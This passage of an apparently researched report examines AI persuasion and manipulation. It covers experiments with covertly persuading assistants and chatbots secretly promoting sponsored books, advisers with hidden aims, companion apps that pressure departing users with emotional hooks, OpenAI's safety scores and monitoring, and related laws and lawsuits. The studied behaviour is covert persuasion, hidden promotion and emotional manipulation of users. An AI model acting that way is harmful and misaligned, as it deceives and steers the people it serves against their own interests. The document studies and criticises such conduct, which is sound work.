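Even so, after five weeks, only a third of the covert assistant's users had had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then gave users in all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income, but it had come up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

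Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. If the question had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21 voters in 100, compared with about one for the covert campaign. The researchers could not distinguish the covert campaign's effect from zero.

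The lack of openings explains only part of this gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assistant's side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Most of the difference must therefore come from what people heard or how long ago they heard it.

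The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect had also had time to fade before the final survey. Among people who gave the assistant an opening to make the argument in the last 24 hours before that survey, the effect on those who heard it was about 0.14 standard deviations, although this group was not randomly selected. Hearing the argument more often did not clearly increase its effect. People whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

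The models themselves could persuade people. In the third week of the familiarization period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Some users noticed the covert campaign. Compared with people who used the ordinary assistant, they rated theirs slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.15 points on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would alienate its customers if it tried this. A more forceful campaign might well do so, but in their study neither users' trust nor the number of messages they sent fell.

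Participants who trusted this assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others. The difference is consistent with the critics' central claim that people who trust an assistant are easier to influence, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The experiment is the best evidence so far for the sceptics' view that a general assistant has trouble changing people's politics without their noticing. Several features, including the payments and the choice of topic, probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Others made it harder because the instructions were restrained and participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. The researchers measured opinions about basic income but not political action.

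The researchers also did not test most of the features that distinguish the newest assistants. People could speak to this assistant, but the researchers did not compare speaking with typing. It did not watch users' surroundings through a live camera. Users chose the subjects, with some encouragement, whereas OpenAI's Dots can message users first. The researchers did not study purchases or private advice either, where users normally raise the subject themselves.

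### When the user asks what to buy

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book using either an ordinary search page or a text chat with one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

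| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | People who noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | not given |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | not given |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Putting a book first, on the search page or in the chatbot's list, had little effect on whether people chose it. They chose it much more often when the chatbot argued for it. With a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% still chose a promoted book.

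Hiding the persuasion weakened it. Compared with search, the openly promotional chatbot persuaded about 39 more people in every 100, and the discreet one about 18 more. This partly supports the view of Velez and colleagues that persuasion can't easily be both strong and hidden. But 18 in 100 is still a large effect for a seller, and about 85% of the people who used the discreet version reported no bias.

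The result differed from that of the basic-income experiment partly because the readers had asked for a book, so the chatbot didn't have to find a way to raise the subject. They probably also cared less about which novel they got than about economic policy, and had fewer reasons to resist the chatbot's suggestions. The same would be true of many small purchases, but perhaps not of a car.

It is harder to tell whether the readers were worse off. After choosing, they could keep the book or exchange it for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no reason for them to be worse than the rest. In a real shop, though, the seller who pays most for promotion might also charge the highest prices.

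Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. This is close to a rough test for manipulation, which asks whether an influence still works once the person knows about it. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. Most people therefore stood by their choice, which suggests that the chatbot had often given them reasons they accepted. But they could choose only between that book and a dollar, and some might have preferred a different book if they could have started again.

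### Hidden aims in financial and personal advice

Bad advice about money or a quarrel can do lasting harm, so researchers cannot ethically test such advice under fully realistic conditions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used invented situations instead. They gave 233 people choices about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the personal cases, a harmful option might be to blame oneself or withdraw. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again.

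Some advisers tried to help, while others had a hidden aim to promote a harmful option, and some of those with the hidden aim also had a list of psychological tactics. In the financial cases, people moved to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the hidden-aim adviser and 28.3% with the helpful one (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In the personal cases, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people chose badly.

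Most people still found the disloyal advisers helpful. In the financial cases, 87% found the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest one. About 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without prompting. This rose to 29% when the adviser also used the tactics, which did not make it much more effective.

These effects are large, but the participants had nothing to lose. Someone who agrees with an adviser about an imaginary subscription might read the terms before paying for a real one. People may also be harder to mislead about a real quarrel, because they know their own friends better than characters in a scenario.

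In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked to a model with a covert aim, and others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could commit small amounts of real money, for instance by staking part of a bonus on the investment plan they had chosen.

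The model changed more people's minds than the cards did on policy and investment, and got more people to stake their bonus on their investment plan. It was much less successful on health. When it was given a covert aim but not told to use manipulative tactics, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Testing an assistant on politics in Britain could therefore reveal little about how it would influence patients in India.

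The team also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only the covert aim, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. This result and that of Sabour and colleagues suggest that an assistant's aim matters more than how manipulative it sounds. A polite assistant with a hidden aim may do as much harm as a pushy one and be harder to notice.

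### Apps that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six companion apps and found that five manipulated users who said goodbye. For each app, they had GPT-4o play the user 200 times, each time holding a short conversation and then saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies.

Across the five apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The apps told users that they were leaving too soon, hinted at a secret, or described holding them by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' well-being, never did this. Companion apps can evidently be built without pressuring users to stay.

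To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent another 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

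Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to answer the more demanding messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt played no detectable part, though it might after months with the same companion. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. When the companion asked one user whether it mattered to them at all, the user reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

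An extra minute is a small harm, and the participants were paid and had only just started using the chatbot. But the experiment shows what studies of opinion cannot, that people did what the chatbot prompted them to do while saying they wanted something else, even though it had given them no reason to change their minds. The most effective message was also one of the least offensive, with only about 4% of the people who replied to it objecting.

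In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid the crudest pressure, but much less reason to avoid hinting that there is one more thing to hear. A general assistant could easily add such a hint to the end of a conversation about recipes.

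## What makers and lawmakers do to limit the risk

OpenAI did considerable safety testing before releasing GPT-Live, and it still checks spoken conversations as they happen. It is harder to tell whether these measures prevent dependence or manipulation, because the tests examine what the model says and don't measure how it affects users.

### Safeguards before and during a call

Testers inside and outside OpenAI tried to make GPT-Live behave unsafely, first on a version with no safety training and then in two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. According to OpenAI's system card, their tactics included scams, impersonation and childlike voices. OpenAI used the early findings to focus on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. It says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but gives no figures for those rounds.

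Spoken replies are harder to moderate than written ones because a listener hears the start before the model has produced the end, whereas an app can hold back a written reply until a second program has checked all of it. OpenAI therefore checks both sides of a spoken conversation as it happens. If the system detects something that may be unsafe, it can steer the model towards a different answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support messages to speech, including the offer of a crisis helpline.

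These checks suit dangers that show up in a sentence or two, such as instructions for self-harm. They are less suited to emotional reliance, which can build over many conversations. Hearing an assistant say "I'm always here for you" after a bad day may simply comfort a user, but hearing it every night for a year could make it easier for her not to call a friend. Ending the call would also be a poor response to someone who has nobody else to talk to.

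Parents who link their account to a teenager's can decide whether the teenager may use ChatGPT's voice, and OpenAI may notify them if it sees signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. The company also trained GPT-Live to behave differently with teenagers. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter protections, and the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it that autumn. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the chatbot failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the promised guardrails did not work. Outside tests are valuable because they can find problems that OpenAI did not think to look for.

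### What a score of 0.82 means

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on two sets of spoken prompts. One came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult cases from its own safety rules and turned them into speech. These are the scores in the three areas closest to dependence, where 1.00 would be perfect:

| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
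|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health, real prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mental health, synthetic prompts | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm, real prompts | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

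GPT-Live-1 did better than its predecessor on nearly every measure, but its score for emotional reliance on real prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.82. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, unacceptable replies rose by half, from 12 in 100 to 18. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it is not statistically significant.

That depends on the size of the test as much as on the model. If the two models answered *n* prompts each, the standard error of the difference is about √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18)/*n*), and a six-point gap becomes statistically significant at about 270 prompts. OpenAI doesn't give *n*, but it was probably smaller than that. With 100 prompts, the result would be compatible with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of four. So the test doesn't show that GPT-Live-1 is worse, but the model could still be a good deal worse.

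OpenAI built the prompt set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode was not yet handling well. This should favour the newer model, because some of the older model's bad answers happened by chance and the set leaves out cases that only the newer model gets wrong. GPT-Live-1 scored lower anyway, which gives a little more reason for concern. People on the free plan get GPT-Live-1 mini, which scored even lower, at 0.78, but no worse than the model it replaced.

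OpenAI warns that the large gains on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use. It derived those prompts from the same kind of rules that it trains its models to follow, so the test resembles the training. The real prompts more often involve long histories, ambiguous remarks and users who persist, and OpenAI says that failures on them can be subtler and less severe.

These scores come from deliberately difficult prompts, so 0.82 does not mean that 18% of ordinary replies encourage dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.03% of messages to ChatGPT showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. If all of those messages were as hard as the test prompts and the model mishandled 18% of them, about one in every 18,500 messages to ChatGPT would get a bad reply. The announcement also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users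 showed such signs. Among the 150 million people who use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, that would be 225,000, though voice users may differ from the rest.

Even the 0.15% figure is uncertain, because such rare cases are hard to detect. If the figure is right, a million users would include 1,500 real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would add about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says its estimates may change significantly.

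The test for emotional reliance uses a language model to check only whether replies follow OpenAI's rules. A bad reply doesn't always do harm, and a user who hears only acceptable replies could still stop seeing her friends. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed on what was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The results of that exercise also depended heavily on the measure. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to encourage people who showed signs of emotional reliance to seek out other people as well. On the automated test, compliance with its rules rose from 50% to 97%, a 94% fall in failures. In real use, OpenAI estimated that failures fell by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The model improved on all three measures, but the automated test alone would have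 made the problem look nearly solved.

### Monitoring and the long conversation

In July OpenAI promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance on GPT-Live. This could answer questions that pre-launch tests can't, such as whether the people who talk to it most become lonelier. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results. When it opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September, its announcement reported scores for interruptions and customer service but none for emotional reliance. Developers can now set the model's tone and conversational style, so a company could make it much more affectionate than ChatGPT. The July scores would be a poor guide to how that version affects users.

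The closest thing to a monitoring result concerns ChatGPT's text models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety card for an August update, describes simulated conversations in which a difficult user reacts to each of the model's replies. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's rules, down from 98.9% for the previous model. OpenAI considers these results comparable, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the new model with real users. The self-harm score fell more sharply, from 96.7% to 90.1%, so OpenAI plans to investigate why its simulated tests and online experiments disagree.

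A small change in the score for single replies can matter more over a whole conversation. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 20% chance of containing at least one failure at the old rate and a 55% chance at the new one. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures lower, and these simulated users are much harder to handle than real ones. But a lonely person who talks to an assistant every evening hears many replies, so even a low failure rate could expose them to failures over time.

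Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, argue that most safeguards judge one turn at a time and can miss a dependence that builds up through replies that are each acceptable. They describe five stages, from using the assistant as a tool to letting it displace other people. If each reply had a 1% chance of moving a user up a stage, there would be no reason to block any single reply, but after 300 replies the user would have a 95% chance of having moved up at least one stage.

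Their alternative is to plan ahead. The system estimates which stage the user has reached and considers sequences of replies, such as comforting her now and suggesting next time that she call her sister. It allows a sequence ρ only if

min over θ of P(no harmful stage in the next *L* turns | ρ, θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here θ is one possible account of how this user reacts, and δ is the risk the designer will accept. Because of the minimum, the sequence has to be safe enough under the most pessimistic account. Among the first replies that allow such a sequence, the system picks the one that leaves the most ways to continue that are both safe and useful.

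The idea fits the problem well, but Picano and Niyato tested the planning only on simulated users. A real system would need to know how much a warm reply increases a person's dependence, and the trials of voice and confiding have not established whether it does at all. The system would also keep a running estimate of how attached each user is. A company that wanted to keep people talking could use that estimate to deepen the attachment, much as Rosenberg's imagined salesman uses his estimate of what a customer fears.

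OpenAI has started work on risks that become clear only over time, but so far this work covers self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. There are too many conversations for human review to cover what it leaves out. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

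### What the other companies promise

In its written rules, OpenAI tells its models to respect users' relationships with other people. Anthropic goes further in the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for comfort, Claude may provide it but should also help them find other support. The constitution's test for manipulation is close to the rough one used earlier for the clinic that pays for referrals: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

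Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a large-scale danger. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions, and since September 2025 it has covered models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company's experiments in which Gemini had a covert aim are part of the same work. An assistant that nudges shoppers towards a more expensive kettle would fall far below the framework's threshold, even if it sold many.

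Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That rule would help restrain an agent that spends money without permission, but it would help less when a user gives permission too readily. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September.

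Meta's promises about Muse mostly concern privacy and permission. These are real protections, but they don't limit how fond of Muse a user becomes.

These documents set out each company's aims, which makes it easier to hold the company to them, but they don't show how often its products fall short. For that, OpenAI's 0.82 figure is more useful than a well-phrased principle, because the company would presumably have preferred not to publish it.

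### A warning that roughly halved persuasion

Another possible safeguard is to warn users directly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short written warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

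In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the warning before the conversation, and all participants gave their opinion before and after it.

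Pooling the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), a large effect for a paragraph of text. The absolute reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. Their views changed 3.50 points less than those of people with no warning, compared with 3.23 points less for people who received only the general warning. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that knowing the chatbot's aim helps much more than knowing it may have one. This is a little discouraging for Rosenberg's proposal that agents state their objectives at the start.

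The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. A serious loss of trust is therefore unlikely, at least straight after one conversation.

None of these experiments included an honest adviser. Every chatbot was trying to persuade, so participants who resisted after a warning were right to be on guard. If the warning made people resist all advice equally, and one conversation in 100 had a hidden aim, it would weaken honest advice in 99 conversations for every one in which it protected someone. The steady trust scores suggest that the warning may be more selective than that, but only an experiment with both kinds of adviser could show it. Orchinik and Rand want future work to look for warnings that make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

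Participants also read the warning only once, immediately before a political argument. People who saw it every morning might soon stop reading it. The warning may also be less effective for shopping, where the user has asked for a recommendation. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand removed only about a seventh of the extra influence that the openly promotional chatbot had compared with ordinary search.

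### "This is an AI"

The most common legal safeguard is much weaker than either of those warnings, because it is only a notice that users are talking to a machine. Luria points out that most users already know this.

A reminder of this kind appears whether the answer is right or wrong, and whether or not a shop has paid for it, so it should not change a user's confidence in the answer. A notice such as "this clinic pays us for bookings" is informative, since an assistant with no such arrangement would have no reason to show it.

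The reminder does protect people who might be deceived, such as a receptionist who takes a call from someone's AI agent. Similarly, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a watermark since 31 July that OpenAI's public tool can detect, which could expose a recording that someone passes off as a human voice. The watermark doesn't help the user in the conversation, who already knows where the voice comes from.

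Reminders that the assistant is an AI might also interrupt a long session and give the user a chance to stop, but messages suggesting a break would do this better. ChatGPT already shows break messages during long sessions.

### European, New York and California law

Lawmakers have written rules on manipulation and disclosure. None of the main rules is specifically about voice assistants, and what each one covers depends on its definitions.

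| Rule | Applies from | Covers a general assistant on a speaker or glasses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, but only where significant harm is at least likely |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Doubtful |
| California, companion chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Probably, if it remembers users and can meet social needs |

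Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

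The ban covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the technique, and the Act's preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. So a company could not escape the ban simply by showing that its model had picked up a wounded tone in training. But the harm must be significant, which narrows the ban a great deal. If an assistant steers a million users to slightly worse dentists, each suffers a small loss, and it is far from clear that a regulator could add those losses together. The preamble also exempts ordinary, lawful advertising, so the Act falls far short of Rosenberg's ban on conversational advertising. Older European consumer law may be more useful against the clinic, because it forbids companies to hide that a seller has paid for a higher place in search results.

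Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Someone talking to her own AI speaker would probably not be notified, but if the speaker phoned a business, the receptionist who answered would need to be.

European law also comes close to Rosenberg's narrowest idea, which was to stop platforms from tracking emotions in the voice or face. At work and in schools, the Act bans systems that infer emotions from such bodily signals, with exceptions for medicine and safety. Elsewhere, operators must tell people who are exposed to such a system. The Act's definition of these systems leaves out those that infer feelings from words alone. How the definition applies to a full-duplex model is also unclear, because the model may respond to a tearful voice without producing a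 label such as "sad".

New York's law covers "AI companions" on any device. It defines these as systems that remember past sessions to personalize the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Replika easily fits this definition. A general assistant might not, since it may never ask an unprompted question about feelings, and the law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Operators must tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

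The California law signed in October 2025 covers chatbots that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because it remembers its users and some of them treat it as company. Muse might too, because it has a name and an avatar. The law exempts productivity bots only if people use them solely for productivity.

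The California law also exempts stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor say things likely to stir the user's emotions. An old speaker that sets timers would be exempt, but the one OpenAI is reportedly developing, which would learn about its owner over time and move as if alive, probably would not. Smart glasses have no exemption of their own, so whether the law covers them depends on the assistant they run.

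California law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. They must also publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives the law more force than a notice requirement usually has.

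A three-hour reminder would probably never have reached anyone in the ChatGPT trial, where even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. It would reach people who spend whole evenings with a companion app, and they may need it most. But someone who confides in an assistant for 20 minutes every night could go years without getting one.

Neither state's law addresses conflicts of interest between a chatbot's maker and its users. A companion chatbot could issue every required reminder, handle a crisis well, and still recommend whichever product earns its maker the most money.

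### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They relied on their general consumer protection laws, which do not depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion, so the same laws could also cover an assistant in a speaker or a pair of glasses.

Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, partly over the unearned trust that critics describe. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend longer with it, according to a summary of the filings in People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say the company abused that trust because the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people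 plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents or friends, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. It concedes that no system is perfect, points to its parental controls and break reminders, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune notes that all the incidents may date from before August, when ChatGPT for Teens came out. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is safer, and a test by Common Sense Media partly supports them. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer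 teenagers a safe product.

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. It may be easier to prove that OpenAI misled people about safety than that ChatGPT's warm manner harmed them. For the first claim, the states can compare what the company told the public with what its own tests and staff had found. For the second, they would have to show that a person who confided in a chatbot and came to harm would have done better without it, which researchers have also struggled to show. In individual cases the chat logs may help, since they record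 exactly what ChatGPT said to a teenager and when.

A settlement could change the product before any judge decides these questions. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state over teenagers and social media. It agreed to pay money and add new safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.
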